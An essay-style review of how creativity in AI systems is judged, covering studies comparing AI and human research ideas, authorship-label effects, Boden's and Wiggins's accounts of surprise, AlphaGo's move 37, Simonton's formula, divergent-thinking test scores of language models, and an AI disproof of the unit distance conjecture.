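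These experiments covered only prompting methods and used a model from 2024. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents from four areas of AI research. Half were proposals by six language models, and half were human papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored close to the papers on presentation (58.2 against 62.5) but far behind on expected success (50.4 against 70.7). One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. The comparison favours the papers, because researchers have already dropped the ideas that did not work by the time they finish a paper, and none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026.

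*rTaste* (2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, on proposing small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the experiments were sound, but most tested the paper's own claims or took a next step that many researchers would have proposed. Few opened a new direction. The AI ideas from 2024 had looked original and then disappointed, whereas these were useful but rather obvious. Part of the difference may come from the task, since a model that starts from one paper is likely to stay close to it.

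### What happens when judges know that an AI made it

Researchers test whether knowing the source of a work affects its ratings by showing people the same work and changing only the label. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind found that people liked paintings less and gave them lower ratings for beauty and worth when they were labeled as AI-made. The label also made paintings seem less creative, especially to people who believe that only humans can be creative.

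Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. All the texts came from ChatGPT. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers learned that an AI was involved. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration with a person, but nothing reliably reduced the effect.

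Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' ratings. Their 254 participants each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a label naming a human writer, a label naming Claude, or no label. The combined rating for creativity, originality, enjoyment and willingness to recommend was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The drop of about 4% from the human label to the AI label is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size, so it does not contradict the larger experiments. The result does not confirm them either, because the stories without a label scored lowest.

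The label had a much clearer effect on how long people thought the story took to write. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human writer and 6 minutes for Claude. People who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, whichever label they saw.

On the product view, any effect of the label is an error, because two copies of the same story are equally good whatever name is at the top. Judges should therefore work blind, but removing the name may not be enough. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers correctly guessed that the work was AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, though they also guessed this in 39% of their reviews of human papers. Rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did in 2024, helps hide who wrote a research proposal but would ruin a poem.

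On the process view, blind judges may lack information they need, like someone who admires a pattern of stones on a beach without knowing that the waves made it. But an AI label may still affect judgments in ways that aren't justified, because it conveys very little about how the system worked and readers guess the rest, for example that the work took six minutes. Even someone who holds the process view has reason to collect blind ratings of value first, and then judge the process on evidence about it.

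### Must a system recognise the value of its own output?

A program that prints random verses will eventually print a good one. If it cannot tell that verse from the others, the person who picks it out seems to have done the important part. Human writers throw away much of what they think of, and choosing what to keep is a large part of their skill. This is a good reason to require that a creative system recognise the value of what it makes. Abraham also treats the maker's judgment as part of creativity, arguing that researchers should ask creators whether their own ideas satisfy them.

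But people can be poor judges of their own work. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we don't think *The Trial* is less creative because of that. On the product view, the quality of a single work doesn't depend on who selected it. A system may not need a separate ability to judge, either. Training that rewards good answers makes a model more likely to produce them, so most of its output could be good even if it couldn't identify the best piece.

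Where a mechanical check exists, a system can run it on its own work and discard what fails. Judging research ideas is harder. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71.4% of the time. But on the study's own ideas, the best of five automatic judges matched the reviewers' ranking only 53.3% of the time, slightly below the 56.1% agreement among the reviewers themselves. Human selection seemed to help, as the ideas that the first author picked from the agent's output averaged an overall score of 5.34, against 4.85 for those that the agent ranked highest.

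Later studies also give reasons for caution, although they do not test the strongest current models. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups of proposals almost equally, but GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted ones higher scores. Only one of the 20 research questions had proposals from both groups, so differences between the questions may partly explain GPT-4.1's higher scores.

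AI judges can err in different directions. *HindSight* reports that they overrate ideas that merely sound novel, while *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers pay too little attention to novelty. A simple correction to their scores is therefore unlikely to work for both tasks. A model that judges ideas poorly can still produce a valuable one, but somebody else may have to pick it out, and that person has some claim to the credit.

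## Testing for surprise: improbable, unforeseen or previously impossible

If you change one word in *Middlemarch*, the result is new and about as valuable as the original, but hardly anyone would call the change creative. Moody (2025), in *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, uses a similar case to explain why Boden added surprise to the standard definition of creativity.

We judge novelty by comparing a thing with what already exists, and surprise by comparing it with what we expected. *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design* (Maher, Brady and Fisher, 2013) describes surprise as novelty relative to expected designs instead of existing ones. Surprise therefore depends on the observer. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) argues that it is an emotion in whoever receives the output, not a property of the creative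 system. Anyone who applies the test has to say whose expectations count.

### Boden's three types of creativity

Each of Boden's three types of creativity has its own kind of surprise. An idea can surprise us because it is unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. Boden associated this kind of surprise with combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Niels Bohr did this when he compared an atom to the solar system, with electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Anyone can put two ideas together at random, but we value the result only if some intelligible link connects them.

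An idea can also surprise us because we had not realised that a familiar style allowed it. This happens in exploratory creativity, when someone works within a conceptual space and finds something its rules permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Boden's example from Charles Dickens, who called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun, but few readers expect seven. Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on your map.

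The deepest surprise comes from an idea that seemed impossible. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded. Tonal music begins and ends in a home key. Arnold Schoenberg dropped that rule, and no composer could have reached his atonal pieces by exploring the old space. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms could not describe benzene until Kekulé proposed that the string could close into a ring.

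Transformation gets the most attention, but Boden (2009) points out in *Computer Models of Creativity* that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. Aschieri demands a new conceptual framework, which in effect means demanding transformation. By that standard, most of what human artists and scientists do would not count as creative.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI, although it is the easiest for people. Her reason was that a program could produce new combinations endlessly but lacked the knowledge to tell which were interesting. One of the best examples she could find was JAPE, which used a network of over 30,000 units to make punning riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Her reason is much weaker now that language models learn from a large part of the public internet. They have many associations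 to draw on, and the difficulty is more that they keep choosing the same ones, such as likening time to a river.

### Wiggins's version in symbols

Critics complained that Boden's account was vague, so Wiggins restated it formally. In simplified form, his description of a creative system has four main parts:

- U is the universe of all possible items, including those that nobody would accept in the present style.
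- R is the set of rules that define the style. The items in U that satisfy R make up the conceptual space, C.
- T is the method of search, meaning the technique that leads a particular creator from one item to the next.
- E is the method of evaluation, which picks out the items worth keeping.

For chorales in the style of Bach, R contains the rules of Bach's harmony. An expert organist and a beginning student may both know these rules but differ in T, the methods they use to find chorales that follow them. The organist can harmonise a new melody at sight, while the student struggles to do it at all, so some chorales that satisfy every rule are out of the student's reach. When the student learns a better technique, T changes and new chorales become accessible, but the style stays the same. Boden's version did not account for this kind of progress because she did not separate the rules that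 define a space from the methods for moving around in it.

A technique can also lead outside the space. Wiggins deliberately chose a negative word for this, "aberration", because people often react with hostility when an artist departs from an accepted style. If what the creator found there is valuable according to E, the creator should revise R so that the style includes it. If none of it is valuable, the creator should revise T instead.

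Transformation in Boden's sense means replacing R with a different set of rules. A creator finds a better set by searching through possible sets, so Wiggins can describe this search with the same parts, one level up. The universe now contains sets of rules instead of pieces of music. A higher-level method leads from one set to another, and a set passes a higher-level evaluation if it allows new pieces that are valuable according to E. On this account, Schoenberg moved from a set of rules that included the home key to a set that did not.

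If transformation is a search over rules, a program that can search can also transform a style, as long as the rules are in a form it can change. Many people have objected that a program only follows its instructions, so it might explore a style but could never create a new one. Boden describes a 1991 graphics program by Karl Sims that did change its own rules. It made random changes to the small programs that generated its images, and sometimes nested one inside another. A person chose the best images, and the program bred the next generation from them. Many images looked nothing like their parents. Boden doubts that they amounted to new styles, however, because a style has to last long enough for someone to explore it, and Sims's program could wreck any pattern in the next generation.

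Boden maintains that exploration differs from transformation because exploration leaves the rules of the space alone, while transformation alters some of them, even if it does so by higher-level rules that stay fixed. But she concedes that the line is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Wiggins adds that a transformation might let in only one unremarkable item, while a creator who only explores might find a masterpiece that nobody else could reach. A previously impossible item is therefore not always more creative than one that was just hard to find.

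Wiggins also thinks that a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules to transform them, a condition that many programs would fail. He classes a happy accident as serendipity. Sims's program changed its rules blindly, so it probably does not meet Wiggins's condition.

According to Boden, some critics go further and argue that no program can acquire a fundamentally new capacity, in the way that evolution produced the first light-sensitive organ. She answers with an experiment at the University of Sussex, where researchers used an evolutionary program to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. The experiment shows that a fundamentally new capacity can arise this way, but Boden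 admits that researchers may never be able to produce one on purpose.

### Surprise as improbability

The simplest way to quantify surprise is by how improbable the event was. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which an event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. An event that was certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

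The most famous example from AI is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, the professional player Fan Hui says that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move. Its surprisal is −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which makes it slightly more surprising than a fair coin landing heads thirteen times in a row.

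The figure is an estimate by a network that had learned to predict human moves. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, reports that the network predicted experts' moves correctly 56% of the time. This made it a good guide to human play, but nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely. Errors in the estimate have little effect on the surprisal, however. If the true chance was 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the surprisal falls by only one bit.

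Choosing at random from the roughly 325 empty points on the board would give that move a surprisal of about 8.3 bits. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human player was about thirty times less likely to play there than someone choosing at random, presumably because players had learned to avoid such moves.

But many terrible moves on the board must have been just as improbable, so improbability does not distinguish move 37 from a blunder. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, remarks in the same account that anyone can make an original move in Go by playing at random, and that a move is truly creative only if it also works.

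### Surprise as a change of belief

Improbability is also a flawed test of surprise because a very improbable outcome may surprise nobody. Imagine a small television screen of 100 by 100 points that shows static, with each point equally likely to be black or white. Any particular pattern has a probability of 1 in 2^10,000, so its surprisal is 10,000 bits, over 700 times that of move 37, but viewers aren't surprised to see it.

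Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and, after the observation, uses Bayes' theorem to calculate new probabilities (the posterior). Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's new probability by log₂(new probability/old probability) and adding the results.

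Suppose a mathematician was 90% sure that Erdős's unit distance conjecture was true. She reads that an AI system has disproved it, and is now 90% sure that it is false. The probabilities of "true" and "false" have moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, so her surprise is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ −0.32 + 2.85 ≈ 2.5 bits.

The first flash of static may surprise you, because you learn from it that something is wrong with the signal. Each later pattern is just as improbable but leaves your beliefs unchanged, so the Bayesian surprise is practically zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this contrast the snow-screen paradox.

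Itti and Baldi tested their measure by tracking the eyes of eight people who watched short clips of street scenes, television and video games. Of 10,192 eye movements, 72% went to places that the measure rated as more surprising than average. The share rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at. The measure predicted people's gaze better than five others, including one based on outliers. But it used only low-level features such as colour and movement, not what the viewers thought about what they were watching. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react to a surprising idea.

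For creative work, the answer also depends on which beliefs we include. The mathematician's 2.5 bits measure her surprise that the conjecture is false. She might then read the proof and find the method less surprising than the result, much as Thomas Bloom came to see the construction as a natural generalisation. Her beliefs about methods probably matter more for judging whether the proof was creative, but they are much harder to list and put numbers on.

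### Measuring surprise in designs

Maher and colleagues took the more practical approach of predicting the next design from the trend and measuring how far the real one departed from it. They used data on 572 cars from 1878 to 2009, with up to nine measurements for each, such as weight, engine displacement and maximum speed. They fitted a straight line to each measurement over time and rated a car as more surprising the further it was from the line. The Ferrari 250LM stood out for its maximum speed in 1964, and the Bugatti Type 41 Royale for its engine displacement.

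This version used cars from the whole period, including those made after the car being assessed, but nobody in 1964 knew how fast the cars of 1990 would be. The researchers therefore fitted a new line for each year, using only earlier cars, and extended it to the year they wanted to predict. They found roughly the same surprising cars as before, except on maximum speed and one of the torque measurements, where a few extreme early cars had shifted the line for all later cars.

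In a third version, the researchers used only cars from the previous ten years, to imitate an observer with a limited memory. The length of this period strongly affected the results. Maher and colleagues see that as an advantage, since older and younger people would also expect different things from a new car. But it means there is no single correct figure for how surprising the Ferrari was.

The method has other limits. It tests one measurement at a time, so it would miss a car that combined ordinary features in an unheard-of way. A car far above a straight trend line may also lie exactly on a curved one. Maher and colleagues left the comparison with human judgments for later, so they showed which cars broke with the trend but not whether anyone was surprised. In earlier work, Maher and Fisher had grouped designs by similarity and counted a design as surprising if it formed a group of its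 own. A laptop with a detachable keyboard did, because all the earlier laptops had fixed keyboards.

These methods measure an observer's surprise, but a creator can be surprised too. Grace and Maher's *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* extends Wiggins's framework to a creator that comes across something unexpected and decides to explore part of the design space in response.

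### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, too many for a program to follow every line of play to the end. Human players have built up conventions over some 3,000 years. They study set sequences called joseki, which they regard as fair to both sides, and learn proverbs such as the advice to play on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence.

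AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

AlphaGo relied on two networks and a search. The policy network, which had learned from human games, suggested likely moves. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because an earlier version that saw many positions from the same game had simply memorised who won. Before each move, the program repeated the following steps many times:

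1. Follow a series of imagined moves from the current position. Favour moves that the policy network suggests, moves that have led to good results so far, and moves that the search has seldom tried.
2. Add a new move at the end of the series.
3. Judge the resulting position with the value network, and also by playing the game out quickly to the end.
4. Use the result to update the estimate for every move in the series.

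AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often during the search. This is safer than playing the move with the best estimate, because that estimate may come from a few lucky trials.

The policy network gave move 37 a low probability, which counted against it. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the search must have given the move a very high value to make up for this. So AlphaGo did not stumble on it as a random player might, although the search involves chance and the same program might have played differently on another day. AlphaGo's reputation for originality also rests on other moves. Halina reports that it regularly broke off joseki early to play elsewhere, and that it introduced a new one that crawls along the second line, known in a proverb as "the route to defeat". Lee Sedol said after the match that moves people had thought creative now looked conventional.

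Whether AlphaGo explored or transformed a conceptual space depends on how we define that space. If the rules of Go define it, AlphaGo only explored it, because all its moves were legal. Halina prefers Boden's broader definition of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that is familiar to a social group. Under that definition, the space is the way human experts played, and she finds a compelling case that AlphaGo transformed it.

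I think "transformed" describes the effect on human players better than it describes what happened in the program.

AlphaGo did not search over rules in Wiggins's sense, because it never considered the proverbs or rejected any. Its play fits his description of aberration better. The program produced moves that worked but fell outside the accepted style, and players revised the style to include them.

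Halina also asks whether AlphaGo solved problems by insight, as some animals seem to. Psychologists have defined insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". In one test, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and a bird can reach it only by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then performed the six-step sequence repeatedly, without a mistake, until it had the food. Researchers who credit such birds with insight suppose that the birds ran through the actions mentally beforehand. These researchers also look for general knowledge of how things work, such as that string bends and that a weight on it will hold it down.

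In Halina's view, AlphaGo has something like the first of these abilities. Its search tries out moves in a simulated game before committing to any of them, and it can find good moves that did not appear in its training. This search is a form of trial and error, as is imagining several plans and dropping the bad ones. Her comparison rests on the fact that the errors happen in simulation and so do not affect the actual game.

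AlphaGo lacks general knowledge. It learned only the standard game on a 19 by 19 board. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and a human expert can adjust to that after a short explanation, but AlphaGo could not play it. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but it had to train separately for each and could not use what it had learned about one game in another. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacked the kind of insight found in animals but was creative in a different way.

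AlphaGo's failure to transfer its skill to other tasks is a good reason not to credit it with general creative ability, but it does not give us much reason to deny that move 37 was creative. We praise a chess champion's best game regardless of the champion's abilities outside chess. The objection is also weaker against newer systems, such as the general-purpose model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

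### How the test goes wrong

People who do not know a field are unreliable judges of surprise. Someone who has never played Go sees nothing odd about move 37, and someone who has read little poetry may be amazed by a stock metaphor. Patent law addresses this problem by requiring that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the art, a test that Simonton adapted for his formula for creativity. With AI, even an expert may not be enough, because a model can apply an idea that is routine in one field to another. A geometer might have been astonished by number systems that a number theorist would have recognised at once. It is safer to ask specialists from every field the work draws on.

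Surprise also wears off. Suppose the mathematician who was 90% sure the conjecture was false now checks the disproof herself and becomes certain. This adds only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits of surprise, although her own check is much better evidence than the announcement. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* likewise describes people's declining response to a repeated stimulus as Bayesian surprise that shrinks with each update. Go players who grew up with AlphaGo's games may find move 37 normal, but that does not make it less creative. We should therefore measure surprise against what people expected at the time. Since hindsight makes it hard to remember what one expected, judges should ideally write down their predictions before they see the work.

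Errors can surprise us as much as discoveries. If the disproof of Erdős's conjecture had contained a hidden mistake, the announcement would still have carried 2.5 bits of surprise for our mathematician. Neither measure of surprise distinguishes errors from discoveries, so a judge has to check separately whether the surprising thing is any good.

Finally, people may be surprised by the machine rather than by the work. Wiggins suggests that some of the surprise arises because a creative system has produced anything of value at all. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. His contemporaries would have been far more amazed by a competent sonnet from a computer than by the same sonnet from a schoolteacher. That kind of surprise reflects low expectations of computers and fades as people get used to them. Blind judging helps keep it from affecting how people assess the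 work.

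## Combining the three criteria, and how AI systems score

Simonton argues in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* that we should multiply the scores for the criteria instead of adding them. His examples are an aeroplane built entirely of cinder blocks, which would be very original but could not fly, and a wheel invented today, which would be very useful but thousands of years too late. Suppose the aeroplane gets 1 for novelty and 0 for usefulness, and the wheel gets the reverse. Adding would give each the same total as a fairly good idea with 0.5 for both, while multiplying would give each zero.

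### Simonton's formula

Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) defines the creativity c of an idea as

c = (1 − p)u(1 − v)

where all the quantities run from 0 to 1:

- p is the idea's initial probability. It is close to 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and close to 0 if it is very unlikely to come up, so 1 − p measures originality.
- u is how useful the idea finally proves to be.
- v is how much the person knew about its usefulness before having the idea, so 1 − v measures surprise.

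An engineer who wants to make a fan quieter might think of copying the ragged edge of an owl's wing, which works quite well. She might instead fit a larger, slower fan, as everyone in her trade does. Or she might accidentally drop the fan, chip its blades and find that it now runs silently.

| Case | p | u | v | Calculation | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good unexpected idea (owl's wing) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.648 |
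| Routine answer (larger fan) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Lucky fluke (chipped blades) | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 × 1 × 1 | 0.999 |

Multiplying the scores makes every criterion necessary. A perpetual motion machine scores zero however ingenious it is, because it cannot work. Multiplying also makes highly creative ideas rare, since most ideas score close to zero and only a few form a long, thin tail. If we added the scores instead, most ideas would land in the middle, and highly creative ideas would be about as common as uncreative ones. Simonton finds that implausible because scientists mostly rely on what they already know.

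Multiplying ratings requires scales with a true zero, which judges' ratings often lack. Suppose judges rate one idea 7 out of 7 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, and another idea 2 for novelty and 3 for usefulness. The products are 7 and 6, so the first idea scores higher. But if a rating of 1 means "not at all useful", we should subtract 1 from every rating before multiplying. The products are then 0 and 2, so the second idea scores higher.

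The chipped fan is a more serious problem. Simonton has a category for lucky guesses that score zero, and his example is someone who impulsively bets on their birth year at roulette and wins. That guess was not original because its initial probability was high. The chipped fan had a very low initial probability, so it falls into the category he labels "creative idea". He might not object to this, because in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) he argues that his definition directly implies that creativity involves blind variation. Using an idea you already know will work is applying expertise, so a creative idea has to be tried before you know whether it works.

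But trying things to see what happens is different from dropping a fan. The formula scores the accident higher than the owl's wing, and it would give nearly full marks to the one good verse from a program that prints random words. Defenders of the process view can say that the engineer had a reason to try the owl's wing and none to drop the fan, and that the formula leaves this out.

Simonton's formula already takes some account of the process. He notes that Einstein's special relativity and the earlier Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction lead to equivalent equations for an experiment on the speed of light. He considers Einstein's explanation more creative because it owed less to physicists' established expertise. A strict product view would have to give equivalent equations the same score. So the dispute with the process view is partly about which facts about the process matter.

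### Judging the whole system

One way to deal with flukes is to look at everything a system makes. Graeme Ritchie, who helped to build the punning program JAPE, proposed a set of criteria for this in 2001 and extended it to 18 in 2007. Judges rate each output for how typical it is of its kind and how good it is. Ritchie also compares the outputs with the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's makers. We can then calculate what share of the output is good, what share of the untypical output is good, and how much of the total output repeats the inspiring set. A program that prints 10,000 random verses, only one of them good, has a success rate of 0.01%, however good that verse is. For a language model, the inspiring set is presumably the training data, which is far too large for judges to know.

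Simon Colton, who made an art program called The Painting Fool, argued in 2008 that a program needs the skill to make things of the relevant kind, the appreciation to tell which are good, and the imagination to depart from what others have made. He compared these qualities to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. This is the idea behind Simonton's multiplication, applied to the program. But Colton was mainly concerned with whether people would perceive a program as creative, and a program might seem creative without being so.

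In 2012, Anna Jordanous proposed a procedure for evaluating creativity instead of a fixed list of criteria. The evaluator states what creativity means in the field being studied, turns that into specific standards, and tests the system against each one. To help with the first step, she compared the vocabulary of academic papers on creativity with that of other papers and derived 14 components of creativity, including originality, value, competence in the field and social interaction. Social interaction was among the most important components for musical improvisation, though it would hardly matter for a mathematical proof. The procedure produces a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses, so two evaluators can at least see where they disagree.

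Researchers in the field often dismiss a program as "mere generation", meaning that it produces output without doing anything that counts as creative. In 2016, Dan Ventura tried to say where mere generation ends. He imagined a series of programs, starting with one that produces random output and going on to programs that copy, memorise, generalise from examples and filter their own results. He concluded that the field had never properly defined the threshold and that the question was probably no longer useful. Current language models generalise, and those that check their own proofs also filter their results, so "mere generation" no longer describes them adequately.

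### How models do on creativity tests

Psychologists rarely have a person's complete works to judge, so they give tests. Most of these measure divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, for example, people imagine the consequences of an improbable event or complete an unfinished drawing.

In 2023 Erik Guzik and colleagues at the University of Montana collected answers to the verbal Torrance test from eight GPT-4 sessions and 24 students, and had professional scorers mark them. GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for originality and for fluency, which is the number of relevant answers. The study was small, and the eight sessions can't be treated as independent test-takers because they all used the same model.

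The largest recent studies use the Divergent Association Task, or DAT, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the list by averaging the distance in meaning between every pair of words and multiplying by 100. "Rosemary" and "prickle", for instance, are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". The test takes a few minutes and needs no human judges.

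*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 answers from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the human scores. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Haipeng Shen, Brian Uzzi and co-authors, 2026) compared answers from 9,198 people with 215,542 answers from models. According to Patel and colleagues, people were slightly ahead on average. The preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, adds that people also did better at the top end of the scale.

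The newest large comparison is *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026). They tested 35 models 700 times each, and their 26,585 human participants averaged 80.86. Their regression implies an average of about 83.5 for Kimi 2.6 and 76.8 for the five ChatGPT models, so some models scored above the human average and others below it. In the fitted curve, scores rise with model size up to roughly 100 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and then fall. That peak may not be real, because a curve of this type has to turn down somewhere and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates. The study also left out the strongest models of late 2026.

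Other tests give a similar picture. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found no significant difference between leading models and a representative sample of Americans on a word association test, while professional actors did better than both. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier study in which people had little time and poor instructions for thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. When people were given more time and better instructions, the chatbots' answers were still better on average, but their best answers no longer beat the best human ones. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings in this area contradictory, as one might expect when results depend so much on the procedure.

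### Why a high score may mean less for a model

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program make 500 lists of ten nouns picked at random from a large dictionary database. On average, these lists scored higher on the DAT than those of any model they tested. They used a newer scoring method, but they cite an earlier study in which random lists also did best under the standard one. Nobody would call the random program creative. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had checked that models score higher when asked for very different words than when asked for any ten words. This shows that the models follow the instruction, but not that following it takes creativity.

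The DAT is still a sensible test for people. They can't look up random nouns during the test, and those who do well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests. But this correlation was found in people, and the same score can mean something different for a machine. A child who can spell "chrysanthemum" probably reads a lot, but a spell-checker can spell it without reading anything. We would need separate evidence that models with high DAT scores also write better stories or find better proofs. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues offer a little, since they found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 both on the DAT and in three kinds of creative writing. But they measured the writing by distance in meaning too, so the two results are not independent.

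Models' scores on the classic tests may also be inflated, because the tests are older than the models and the training data may contain the questions along with high-scoring answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* therefore recommends treating the reported advantages of models as upper limits. It also criticises a study in which GPT-4 beat 151 people, because the researchers let GPT-4 produce as many answers as it could, then cut the number to match each person's. This equalised the number of answers but not how extensively the model and the person had searched for them.

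Finally, the DAT measures the distance between words but not their usefulness, so it covers at most half of the standard definition of creativity. To test usefulness too, Nakajima and colleagues asked for words that are very different from each other but still related to a given cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. Smaller models often did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue well but were closer together. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes their answers more cautious.

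### A full assessment: the unit distance disproof

Mathematics avoids most of these problems, because a solution to an open problem cannot come from an answer key, and its usefulness does not depend on a measure of distance between words. To apply the three criteria to OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, we need to know roughly how it works. Alon and colleagues simplify the construction as follows:

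1. Take a large number system in which each number corresponds to a list of f points in the plane. Choose it so that some ordinary prime number splits into many factors.
2. Combine these factors to make a large set U of numbers for which all f points lie at distance exactly 1 from the origin.
3. Collect the numbers in a suitable grid whose f points all lie within some fixed distance of the origin. If you add a member of U to a number well inside this region, you get another number in the collection.
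4. Keep only the first point for each number. Whenever two numbers differ by a member of U, their points are now exactly one unit apart.

The collection has at most A^f points and at least about B^f unit distances, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The exponent log B/log A therefore exceeds 1 by a fixed amount as f grows, which Erdős had thought impossible. In the simplified version, the excess is only about 6 × 10^−38, far below Sawin's 0.014. The best known upper limit for the exponent is still 4/3, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

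**Novelty.** The result was historically new, but most of the ingredients were not. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to find number systems that can grow without their numbers becoming too thinly spread. Other mathematicians had since used such systems to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a trick similar to the second step for another purpose. The new part was applying these systems to distances in the plane while keeping the region fixed.

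**Usefulness.** Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the disproof, writes that he quickly convinced himself that it was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes only two earlier published theorems, and a separate version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two. It is less clear how much mathematicians learn from the proof. Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better. The disproof shows that number theory is more relevant to such problems than anyone suspected, but it doesn't provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

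**Surprise.** Most experts believed the conjecture. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try disproving it. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were easy. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within a month or so.

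The method is less surprising than the result. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be "look for a counterexample". This takes only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it is worth more to someone who believes the conjecture. A later hint would be to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine mathematicians would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one.

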